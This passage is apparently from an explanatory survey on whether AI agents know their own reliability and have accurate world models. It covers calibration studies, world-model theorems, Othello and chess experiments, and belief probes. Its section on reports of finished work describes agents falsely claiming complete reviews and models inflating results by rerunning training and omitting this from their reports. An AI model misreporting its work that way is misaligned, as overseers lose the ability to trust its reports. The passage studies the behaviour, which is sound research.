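On the harder set, overconfidence was 15, 24 and 41 points. GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, but a user who knew its average success rate could have matched or beaten even its Brier score by predicting that rate for every task. GLM-5.2's estimates may still contain some information, because overconfidence also worsens the Brier score.

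Models that predict the same chance of success can also differ widely in how often they succeed. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of solving one task, but GLM-5.2 solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

Leading commercial models no longer all overrate their own work. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports preliminary experiments in which agents rebuilt programs from scratch and then estimated their own score out of 100 on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by an average of 20 points, and GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated itself. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points.

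However, Opus 5 averaged about 97, which left little room for overconfidence. When it did badly, it was as overconfident as the older models. On one very difficult program, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed about 70 but scored 7 and 14.5, respectively. Even if an agent is modest about easy work, overconfidence about hard work makes it dangerous in the cases that matter most.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that three newer models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, tended to overestimate their running times. Earlier models guessed about an hour and a half for almost any program. Opus 4.8 looked well calibrated because its runs happened to average 85 minutes, but GPT-5.5's runs averaged 17.5 minutes, so the same guess was much too high.

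None of these experiments measured how well GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 predict their own success, so they can't show whether the newest models are still overconfident. The question still matters, since Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that neither Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard expected of an employee on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI.

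### Reports of finished work

After an agent finishes a job, users usually see a written report rather than a probability that it succeeded. The report may be wrong about what the agent did or how good the result is.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files, for example to check a billing service for security flaws. The files all fit within the amount of text each model can process at once. The researchers checked the logs to see which files each agent had opened, and counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

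In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 52.8% of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it did not mention the gap. The combined rate of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, while agents that opened every file missed 32%.

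These rates may not apply to ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues designed five demanding scenarios after simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. But the errors are striking because the agents' own logs recorded which files they had opened, so the agents did not have to predict anything.

Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, in which case admitting a gap could lower an agent's reward. Alternatively, agents may have nearly always finished the work during training, so they never had to learn the difference between finishing it and saying they had. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

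A misleading report can have causes other than a bad self model. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a better way to train language models. Epoch compared the results with a method that people had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, after an adjustment for Sol's slower training, and Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

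Both models reported better results than this. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which made it more likely that one would score well by luck. Their logs show that both recognised this would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them.

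This was a single research task, and Owen and Bye leave open whether the models were cheating, confused or behaving incoherently. But better calibration alone would not have fixed these reports, because the models had already recorded the problem in their logs. The researchers had to check each result themselves, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the research.

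## What does skilled behaviour prove about a system's world model?

An agent that judges its own work badly may still do the work well. If an agent on a hospital ward keeps completing long tasks, the hospital might conclude that it must have a good model of the ward. Researchers have long disagreed about whether skill requires such a model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so an agent that keeps observing and reacting needs no internal model.

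Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can reach enough different multi-step goals must have learned to predict what its actions will do. Their theorem also limits how wrong those predictions can be.

### The theorem

The environment has a finite number of states. When the agent takes an action in state *s*, the environment moves to state *s′* with a fixed probability *P*, called a transition probability. The agent sees each state exactly, has at least two actions, and can get from any state to any other. A full list of these probabilities would be a complete world model, in the sense of a predictor of consequences.

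A goal is a series of steps to complete in order, and its *depth*, *n*, is the number of steps. A goal can also offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot's goal may be to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

The *failure rate*, *d*, limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible agent. For every goal of depth *n* or less, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − *d* times the highest achievable probability. If the best possible agent would succeed 60% of the time, an agent with a failure rate of 0.1 must succeed at least 54% of the time.

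Anyone who can see which actions such an agent chooses for which goals can calculate an estimate *P̂* of every transition probability, with an error of at most

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *d*))).

For a depth of 50 and a failure rate of 0.1, the denominator is 49 × 0.9 = 44.1. If *P* is 0.5, the error is at most about 0.11. Even an agent that usually fails needs a good model if its goals are long enough. With a failure rate of 0.9, the same limit applies at a depth of 442. The result holds however developers built or trained the agent.

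### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose a hospital robot pushes a stiff door that opens with probability *P* on each push. A researcher gives it the goal of pressing a green or red button and then pushing the door 20 times. The robot succeeds if it presses green first and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it presses red first and the door opens more than *k* times.

If *P* is 0.3, the best choice is red for every *k* up to 5 and green from 6 onwards. The researcher raises *k* from 0 to 20, sees the robot switch at 6, and estimates *P* as 6/20, or 0.3, from the robot's choices alone.

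A less reliable robot may switch a little early or late. With a failure rate of 0.1, it can choose the worse alternative only when that alternative succeeds at least 90% as often as the better one, which limits how far the switch can be from the right place. Each push takes two steps, one to reach and push the door and one for the outcome. The button adds one step to the total, so a depth of 50 allows 24 pushes.

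The agent "contains" a world model in the sense that an observer can calculate the probabilities from its choices. Richens and colleagues do not claim that the agent uses these probabilities to plan.

### Rare events

The limit on the error is much less reassuring when *P* is small. The table uses a failure rate of 0.1 throughout.

| True probability | Largest error at depth 50 | Largest error as a multiple of the probability | Depth needed to keep the error within half the probability |
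|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 0.064 | 0.6 | 81 |
| 0.01 | 0.021 | 2.1 | 881 |
| 0.001 | 0.0067 | 6.7 | 8,881 |

For an event with a 1% probability, the error can be twice that probability, so the theorem doesn't rule out an agent that ignores the event.

The robot can pass all the tests even if it is convinced that an event never happens, when it really happens in 3% of attempts. Because of this belief, the robot always bets on the lower number of occurrences. Its bet that the event won't happen in any of the 24 attempts succeeds 48% of the time, compared with 52% for the best bet, which is within the 10% allowance. For every *k* of 1 or more, the robot's bet is the right one.

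An error like this can seriously harm patients. Suppose giving a drug gains 1 unit when it does no harm and loses 99 when it injures the patient. An agent that assigns this injury zero probability will give the drug to everyone. If the true risk is 3%, that loses an average of 2 units per patient.

Other goals could reveal more about rare events. The robot might have to choose between making an event happen only on the first of 24 attempts and making it happen on exactly two of them. The second is more likely whenever *P* is above 0.36%, so a robot that chooses well has to know whether *P* is above or below that figure. But if *P* is 1%, even the better choice succeeds only 2% of the time, and few people would test an agent on goals that nearly always fail. Richens and colleagues conclude that an agent with limited reliability or limited depth may need only a sparse model that covers the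 more common transitions.

### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

An agent that cares only about the next step may not need to know any transition probabilities. To choose the antibiotic with the better immediate effect, it only has to know which one works more often. It makes the same choice whether the drugs cure 90% and 80% of patients or 9% and 8%.

Richens and colleagues prove that even if a system chooses perfectly for every immediate goal, there is no limit on the error in a world model inferred from its choices. Their proof uses a case where every action leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Every choice is then optimal, whatever those probabilities are, so they can't be inferred from the choices. A hospital therefore can't use this theorem to conclude from a system's long record of good one-step recommendations that it predicts outcomes well.

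### Chance and hidden states

The original theorem assumes that the agent never chooses at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but its guarantee is weaker. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that picks a button by tossing a coin always achieves at least half the best success rate, and its choices reveal nothing. With 24 attempts and a failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error in estimating a probability of 0.5 rises from 0.11 to 0.19. For a probability of 0.01, it rises from 0.021 to 0.09.

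The result holds even for an agent that can't see anything. The goals have no time limit, so a robot that wanders at random will eventually reach the door as often as it needs to. It needs knowledge only to choose between the two buttons at the start.

But this works only if the goals refer to the true state of the world. As Cifuentes points out, an agent whose goals refer only to its observations may not need to know the true transition probabilities. For example, a hospital might want an agent to restore patients' kidney function but score it on whether a kidney test returns to normal. The agent then has to predict the test result, which may not require knowing what is happening to the kidneys.

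Nayebi (2026) studies goals of this second kind in *What Capable Agents Must Know*. The agent bets on whether a series of actions will lead to a certain observation, such as a normal blood test two days after stopping a drug. If its bets are nearly as good as possible on average, it must usually be right when the odds are far from even.

An agent must also remember past events that affect what happens next. Suppose two patients have identical results today, but only one received a harmful drug yesterday. The chance of an abnormal test tomorrow is 80% for that patient and 20% for the other. An agent that bets the same way on both patients' tests wins half its bets on average, when it could have won 80%.

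Simple bets show only whether a probability is above or below 50%. To recover the probability itself, Nayebi has the agent choose between betting on the observation and entering lotteries with known odds. With ten lotteries and bets that fall an average of 1% short of the best possible, the root-mean-square error can still be as high as 15 percentage points. This is an average, so the error for a particular drug could be larger.

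### Knowledge of causes

An agent needs more knowledge to cope with changed surroundings than to pursue new goals. Suppose the records of one hospital ward show that patients without a fever seldom have an infection. On a second ward, every patient has taken paracetamol, so fevers are rare but infections are just as common. An agent that stops antibiotics whenever there is no fever does well on the first ward and badly on the second. To do well on both, an agent has to take into account that infection causes fever and that lowering the fever doesn't cure the infection.

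*Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a general version of this. If an agent is told what has changed and still makes nearly optimal decisions without retraining, and can do this for a large enough set of changes, it must have learned an approximate model of what causes what. The proof again finds the point where the agent's decision switches, here by combining different changes in varying proportions. The model is exact if the agent is optimal, but a less reliable agent's model may miss weak causes.

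The required set of changes includes changes to every variable in the environment. The theorem also covers only decisions that don't influence the outcome by changing the environment, such as a diagnosis that is simply right or wrong. Richens and Everitt expect that it can be extended to other decisions, and that an agent that copes with fewer changes must still have learned some of the causes. Good results on three similar wards would therefore be weak evidence that an agent has a full causal model.

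An agent can know the average effect of every action exactly and still not know what would have happened in a particular case if it had acted differently. Nayebi shows this with a case structured like this one. Suppose half of treated patients recover, and so do half of untreated patients. The drug may make no difference to anyone, or it may save half the patients and kill the other half, and the recovery rates would be the same either way.

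### Do language-model agents meet the conditions?

Hospitals break several of the theorem's assumptions. Transition probabilities change when bacteria become resistant or the hospital updates its software. The proof also requires the agent to return to the same state and repeat an action dozens of times, but a patient who has died can't return to an earlier state. The theorem therefore doesn't directly cover environments where irreversible harm is possible, including many where decisions are high-stakes.

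The requirement for competence is also strict. The proof needs about *n* either-or goals for each transition, though not every goal. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transition probabilities, and a language-model agent on a ward faces vastly more situations. If the agent fails completely at even one of the required goals, its failure rate is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing. The failure rate is also hard to measure, because it depends on how well the best possible agent would do, which nobody knows for a real ward.

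The conclusion may hold even for agents that fail at some goals. Richens and colleagues trained agents on 500 to 10,000 random steps in an environment of the size just described, and every agent failed completely at some goals. Even so, with goals of depth up to 50, the probabilities calculated from the agents' choices were off by an average of 0.034 for the agents with the most training and 0.157 for those with the least. However, these agents had an explicit world model from the start and used it to plan, so the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from an agent's choices, but not that a language model acquires one.

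*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) applies more closely to language-model agents. It proves that an agent that can carry out a set of intentions expressed in language, such as picking up a block, must have a partial world model. A partial model covers only some situations and actions, so an agent that places routine orders well may have no model of what happens when a pump fails.

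Khetarpal and colleagues also simulated a robot arm that stacked blocks, and gave it a perfect simulator to plan with. The robot still failed badly when its list of available actions was wrong, so an accurate model of the world did not make up for a mistaken model of its own abilities.

An agent's either-or choices could also help to find mistakes in its model of the world. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts consistently on its model, the same method recovers that model, even if it is wrong. A hospital might then learn what an agent expects a drug to do without relying on what the agent says. Leading language models may be consistent enough for this in some areas, since Smolin and Wilder could predict most of the models' answers from a single inferred belief.

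If the probabilities calculated from an agent's choices are wrong by more than the theorem allows, the agent's failure rate must be higher than assumed on at least one goal, even if it has passed every test so far.

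## How are hidden errors in a world model found?

An agent can pass every test and still have errors in its world model if no test covers them. To find such errors, researchers compare how a model continues different histories, watch what it learns from a few new examples, and search for inputs that make it fail.

### Same state, same future

Suppose a pump gives a patient a dose of painkiller at each press of a button, allows 20 presses, and then locks until a nurse resets it. The pump is a *finite automaton*, a system with a limited number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Its state is the number of presses used, from 0 to 20. A model that always predicts the next press will work is right in 20 of the 21 states. But the model doesn't count presses, so it can't predict when the pump will lock.

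Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, prove that a model has recovered the whole automaton if it predicts the valid next steps perfectly after every history. A model that predicts them almost perfectly may have recovered little of it. In a version of Connect Four with 1,000 rows, a program that picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without tracking the board.

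Their tests therefore look further ahead and compare pairs of histories. The *compression* test uses pairs that lead to the same state. For example, "press" and "press, press, reset, press" both leave one press used, so exactly the same continuations should be valid after each. The score is the share of such pairs for which the model accepts the same continuations after both histories.

*Distinction* measures how well a model distinguishes histories that lead to different states. For example, 15 more presses will all work after five presses but not after six, so that continuation separates the two histories. Recall is the share of such continuations that the model accepts after the first history and rejects after the second. Precision is the share of the continuations the model treats this way that actually separate the histories. The model that predicts every press will work has perfect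 compression, because it treats all histories alike, but its recall is zero.

### A map of Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tried this on street directions. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on routes between Manhattan's 4,580 intersections. Each route listed a start, a destination and the turns between them. One network learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes after random changes to street lengths, and one from random walks.

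The researchers then forced detours to test whether errors in the networks' maps mattered. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the network's turn with a random legal one that still left a route to the destination.

| Training routes | Legal next turns | Compression | Distinction recall | Valid routes, no detours | 1% detours | 10% detours | 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
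| Shortest | 100% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, varied lengths | 100% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Without detours, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, about a third of trips failed. The network's training routes averaged just under 40 turns, and at that length about a third of trips would meet a detour. This suggests that a single unexpected turn was usually enough to make the network fail.

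Even for the network trained on random walks, the map that the researchers drew from its routes had some streets that ran in impossible directions and others that needed flyovers. Random errors don't explain this, because when the researchers added errors to correct routes at the same rate, the map they drew from those was much closer to the real one.

The same paper reports a similar contrast in the board game Othello. A network trained on artificially generated games scored well on both tests and kept making legal moves after being forced to make moves it had not chosen. A network trained on championship games scored badly and began making illegal moves as soon as this happened. Expert games, like shortest routes, include few of the states that a disturbance can lead to.

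The main limitation is that someone must write down the true automaton, and nobody can do that for a patient. But part of the method works without it. A hospital could give an agent the same patient's record twice, rearranging only entries whose order makes no medical difference. If the agent prescribes different doses, it has made a compression error, which the hospital can detect without knowing the right dose.

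### Learning from a few examples

A model's answers to a fixed set of questions may not show how it will handle a new kind of question. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests this with an *inductive bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some patterns to others when many fit the few examples it has seen. A physicist who sees ten measurements of a planet will extrapolate using Newton's laws, and a model that has learned those laws should do the same.

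The simplest version uses a counter that moves along a row of five squares, starting on the first. "Right, left, right" and "right, stay" both end on the second square. The tester gives each square a random label, 0 or 1, trains the model further on 100 labelled sequences, and asks it to label new ones. The tester repeats this many times with different random labels. A model that has learned the squares will give those two sequences the same label nearly every time, and its labels for sequences that end on different squares will be independent of each other.

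A transformer always preferred a legal next move, but it scored only 0.48 for treating the same square alike and 0.68 for telling squares apart, on a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect.

For the experiment with planets, the researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted where planets would go almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999, which means that it accounted for over 99.99% of the variation in their positions. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, that force is proportional to

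*m*₁*m*₂/*r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and its star and *r* is the distance between them.

The model predicted the forces badly. The researchers took its predictions for five samples of solar systems and ran a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The program returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which leaves out distance. As a control, they gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities. From that method's predictions, the same program found Newton's law all five times.

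The model had enough information to determine the forces. A light planet follows practically the same orbit whatever its mass, so the orbit alone can't reveal the force on it. But the researchers had also given the model two correct forces from every system they tested it on. Since the masses stay constant within a system, the model only had to work out how force changes with distance. It also failed in a version where the two bodies had similar masses.

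The five formulas are weaker evidence that the model follows five laws of its own, because a formula search returns a formula even for noisy predictions, and different noise can produce different formulas.

A model can also score low on the probe and still have learned something useful. On Othello, a trained transformer scored no better than an untrained one at treating identical boards alike, and worse at telling boards apart. But when the researchers taught both to predict which player had more pieces, the trained one reached 96% accuracy and the untrained one 75%.

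Another Othello result suggests that such networks learn only enough about the board to predict legal moves. Vafa and colleagues took a network trained only for that task and trained it further to draw the current board. It often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal moves on its faulty board were frequently the same as on the real one.

### Searching for failures

Random detours may miss a rare error. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (Balogh and Jelasity, 2026) uses an opponent that deliberately looks for errors. The paper calls a model *sound* if it never produces an invalid next step after a valid history, so a single counterexample proves it unsound.

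Researchers trained 24 networks on records of chess games and had each play Black against several automated opponents that made only legal moves. The strongest opponent chose the move after which the network gave the highest probability to a single illegal reply. An opponent succeeded if the network made an illegal move or declared the game over too early.

None of the networks was sound. One, trained on 10 million random games, made legal moves 99.86% of the time in ordinary test games. But the strongest opponent made it break the rules in 97.2% of games, about half the time by wrongly ending the game. These games lasted an average of 51 moves after the opening, and the network made about 26 of them. At the error rate seen in the test games, only about 4% of such games would have contained an error.

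A network trained on 16 million human games seemed much safer, as the same attack succeeded in about 39% of games from familiar openings. Balogh and Jelasity suspected that the network was choosing moves that led to positions like those in its training data, so they began other games with random legal moves. After 60 random moves, the attack succeeded in 86% of games, and an opponent that moved at random succeeded in 50%, up from 11%.

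The attacks also exposed a shortcut in many of the networks, which suddenly became unreliable once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in training. The rules of chess don't change at move 151, so these networks had learned something about game length that has nothing to do with the board.

A high attack rate does not predict failure in ordinary use, where nobody picks the worst move every time. A model may also be unsound even if an attack fails, since a better attack might succeed. In this study, the opponent that chose the moves to which the network assigned the lowest probability was often no more effective than random play. A tester who used only that opponent would have thought several networks much safer than they were.

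### What is known about frontier models?

The networks in these experiments were small, with at most 1.5 billion weights, and had learned only one subject. The 2024 study by Vafa and colleagues also tested eight general language models on puzzles about three people in three seats. "A is in seat 1 and B is in seat 2" and "A is in seat 1 and C is in seat 3" imply the same full arrangement, so the same further statements should be possible after either one. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but its compression score was 0.21 and its distinction recall was 0.56.

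In a small 2025 trial, Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet and ten correct forces, and asked for the remaining 440. They reported that most of the predictions were poor. Knowing Newton's law from textbooks was evidently not enough for the models to apply it here, but the instructions didn't tell them that the numbers were forces.

These models are now old. More recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 games without instructions. The player has to discover what the objects are, what each action does and what counts as winning. A score of 100% means finishing every level in no more actions than a human baseline, so a model can't score well by trying every possible action.

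In spring 2026, leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 recorded games and finds that models often noticed what an action did without working out the rule behind it. Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level of one game in 37 actions even though its reasoning wrongly described a click as teleporting its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

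ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra had used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. The model wrote each game's mechanics as compact logical rules in its own shorthand, and used them to plan and to track the game's state. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100%.

This is better evidence of a world model than a record of legal moves. Later levels combine the rules in new ways, so a wrong theory that survives one level is likely to fail on another. But the score doesn't measure whether the system has learned rules that no level requires. ARC Prize also cautions that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals. A model could therefore score 100% without having to estimate a 1% risk. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, accepts that the system builds symbolic world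 models and says the key question is how robust they are.

The result also depends on the harness. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when the harness carried forward only the notes the model saved, and 99.9% when the harness preserved the model's reasoning between steps. A hospital would have to test the language model with the harness it plans to use.

Harnesses can also make a world model easier to check. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which a model writes each game's rules as a program, tests the program against everything observed so far, and plans with it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95% on the public games with this harness and 13% without it, though some of the gain may come from rerunning games that scored below 80 and keeping the better result. A program can also fit every past observation and still be wrong.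 For example, a program that gives the painkiller pump no limit fits every observation until the pump first locks.

Someone who knows the true rules can compare a written program with them directly. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) sets out such a test for five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The test measures *coverage*, how much of the reference model the generated one reproduces, and *precision*, how much of the generated model is correct. For example, if there are ten true transitions and a program lists eight, six of them correct, its coverage is 60% and its precision is 75%. But the comparison stops three transitions from the start, so it would miss a wrong limit on a pump that locks after 20 presses.

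Longer comparisons matter because small errors compound over the steps of an agent's task. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which language models predicted the next state of simple text-based environments with about 99% accuracy, but it treats consistency over many steps as a separate test.

### When is a faulty model good enough?

A model can be wrong about many things and still be safe for a limited task that doesn't depend on them. An agent that can't tell whether kidney failure was caused by dehydration or by gentamicin may still handle gentamicin doses well, because patients with either kind need less of the drug. If the hospital later asks it to treat the kidney failure, the error becomes dangerous, since only the dehydrated patients clearly need fluids.

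The network trained on random walks in Manhattan also shows that some errors are harmless. It failed the compression test half the time but reached its destination on 97% of trips, even when each turn had a 50% chance of a detour. It can be wrong about several turns at an intersection as long as the one it picks is right.

How often disturbances occur can matter more than how well a model does without them. Suppose a hospital used these networks to direct ambulances, and a valid route gained 1 unit while an impossible one lost 4. With no detours, the network trained on shortest routes would gain an average of 0.95 per trip. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, it would lose 0.55. The network trained on random walks would still gain 0.85 when the chance of a detour was 50%. But nothing in its training favoured short routes, so the network trained on shortest routes could be the better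 choice on a day without road closures.

The hospital would then need a way, separate from the network, to detect a closure and stop using the network. Ordinary software can do part of this job. It can use a street map to reject an impossible turn before the driver takes it, and it can block a prescription for two drugs that nobody should combine. It can't detect a dose that is within the permitted range but wrong for a particular patient, so preventing that error still depends on the agent's world model or on a person who checks the order.

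## When does a pattern inside a network count as a belief?

If a pharmacist could read from an agent's activations whether it assumed a patient's kidneys were healthy, she could stop a wrong dose before the patient received it. Researchers try to read such assumptions with a *probe*, a small classifier trained on a language model's activations. They collect statements they know to be true or false, feed each one to the model, and record the activations at the last word in one of the later layers. A word's activations can draw only on that word and the ones before it, so only the last word's can reflect the whole statement. The probe turns these activations into a number between 0 and 1, and is trained to give numbers close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. It receives only the activations, not the statement itself, and training it doesn't change the language model.

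A probe can succeed at this without finding anything the model believes. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) compare such a probe to someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the predictions of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts do well, but they are the opposite of what the uncle believes. On the ward, an agent's activations might contain a patient's blood results. A probe could learn which results mean kidney failure even if the agent never draws that conclusion. The probe would then indicate kidney failure while the agent ordered a full dose.

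### Four standards

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), the same two philosophers, Herrmann and Levinstein, later proposed four standards for telling a belief from a pattern that merely contains information: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A pattern can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree, and the better it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

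Accuracy means that the pattern is mostly right about things the system ought to know. The main reason to say that a system has beliefs is that true beliefs would explain its success, and a pattern that is usually wrong can't explain it. Researchers need questions with settled answers to test accuracy, but on those questions truth coincides with many other properties, such as being widely believed or appearing in textbooks. A probe that detects one of these properties instead of truth would pass the test but could fail on open questions, where people would most like to use it.

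This has happened with a much simpler property. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about several subjects, such as animals and cities, and the probes did well on a subject left out of the training. Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30B, and tested the probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The ranges in the table cover probes at three layers.

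| Statements in the test | Accuracy, scientific facts | Accuracy, companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original statements | 81–83% | 72–77% |
| Negated statements | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated statements, after more training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 18% on the negated facts, because it would have misjudged the negation of every statement it judged correctly. The probes scored higher than that but below chance. Even after extra training that included the original versions of the test statements and negated statements about the other subject, they scored close to chance. They had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth only in sentences without a negation.

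Coherence rules out this kind of failure. A pattern that marks "the kidneys are failing" as true should mark "the kidneys are not failing" as false. Otherwise nobody could say which the system believes. Rewording a statement also shouldn't change the result. Testers can check coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent pattern can't mark both "even" and "odd" as likely.

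In 2022, Burns and colleagues built a method on this idea, Contrast-Consistent Search, which trains a probe on pairs of opposite statements without telling it which one is true. If *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ are the probe's numbers for a statement and its negation, training minimises the average of

(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term penalises pairs that don't add up to 1, and the second stops the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Burns and colleagues' probes were often more than 80% accurate. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried the method on simple statements and their negations, the probes satisfied the formula almost perfectly, but their accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At one layer, the probe's output averaged 0.99 for statements without a negation and 0.01 for statements with one. It had learned to detect the negation, which satisfies both terms whether or not the statement is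 true.

A stricter coherence test would catch that trick but not all others. The facts in a consistent novel fit together as well as facts about the world do, so a pattern that tracks what is true in the story would also pass.

Uniformity means that the same way of reading the pattern works for every subject. Without it, nobody could rely on a probe in a subject where they didn't already know the answers. Researchers can test for it by training a probe on some subjects and trying it on others. Azaria and Mitchell's probes did well on this test but later failed on negations, so uniformity across subjects is not enough either. There is also some evidence that models lack uniformity. In 2023, Marks and Tegmark found that the weighted sum of activations that best separates true statements from false ones seemed to differ between positive and negated statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein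 treat uniformity as a practical requirement. A system that kept track of the truth in different places for different subjects would have beliefs in some sense, but no single probe could read them.

Use means that the pattern helps determine what the system does. The forecaster's reversed predictions don't meet this condition, because they don't help determine what the uncle does. Researchers test for use by altering the pattern and checking whether the system's behaviour changes. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether statements were true, shifted its activations from "true" towards "false", and checked whether its answers got worse. A pattern that controls only the choice between the words "true" and "false" could pass this test. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a harder test, in which someone going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the model's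 representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the pattern affects its reasoning about what to do as well as its verdicts on what is true.

The fact that a model uses a pattern to choose its answers doesn't prove that the pattern is a belief, because it might represent what most people think. It is also hard to predict how a model's answers would change if its beliefs changed, because true beliefs help both honest and deceptive systems, but those systems would say different things.

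### A network that keeps track of a board

Researchers do know what to expect in a board game. Othello-GPT is a small network trained only to continue lists of Othello moves. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) trained 64 probes on its activations, one for each square, to tell whether the square was black, white or empty. Probes that were small neural networks identified the state of the squares with high accuracy, but linear probes, which only compute weighted sums of the activations, did badly.

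*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains why. The network records whether a piece belongs to the player whose turn it is, not the piece's colour. Suppose one number in the activations is +1 for that player's pieces and −1 for the opponent's. Then +1 means black on Black's turns and white on White's turns, so a weighted sum meant to detect black pieces is right on only half the turns. Linear probes trained to detect "mine", "yours" and "empty" did work. A probe may therefore fail only because it was trained to detect the wrong property. If a hospital found no pattern for "the kidneys are failing" in its agent's activations, it couldn't conclude that the agent had no belief about the kidneys.

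*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an analogy in which an Othello player hears calls that nearly always name legal moves, and then finds two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches the board. The grid is strong evidence that the caller is following the game, but to be sure that the calls depend on the grid, the player would have to move a seed and check whether the calls change.

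The researchers did the equivalent by changing Othello-GPT's activations to match a different board, and its predicted moves changed accordingly. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), a simple linear change is enough. The intervention is better evidence than the probes, because a probe can easily read the board from a network's activations whether or not the network uses it. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe worked even on a single-layer network, which has little further processing that could use the board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports evidence for a board representation in seven families of models, including Mistral and Qwen2.5.

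Othello-GPT meets the standard of use better than any truth probe so far. It provides little evidence about uniformity because it was trained only on Othello. Its accuracy may also be limited, since the Othello network that Vafa and colleagues tested often produced the wrong board.

A common objection is that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next word. Levinstein and Herrmann reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for having descendants, and people track the truth because doing so helps with that. Othello-GPT was likewise rewarded only for predicting moves, and it learned to track the board because that helped it predict them. Goldstein and Levinstein also reject the objection that memorisation and shallow shortcuts explain everything language models do.

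### Is belief a matter of behaviour?

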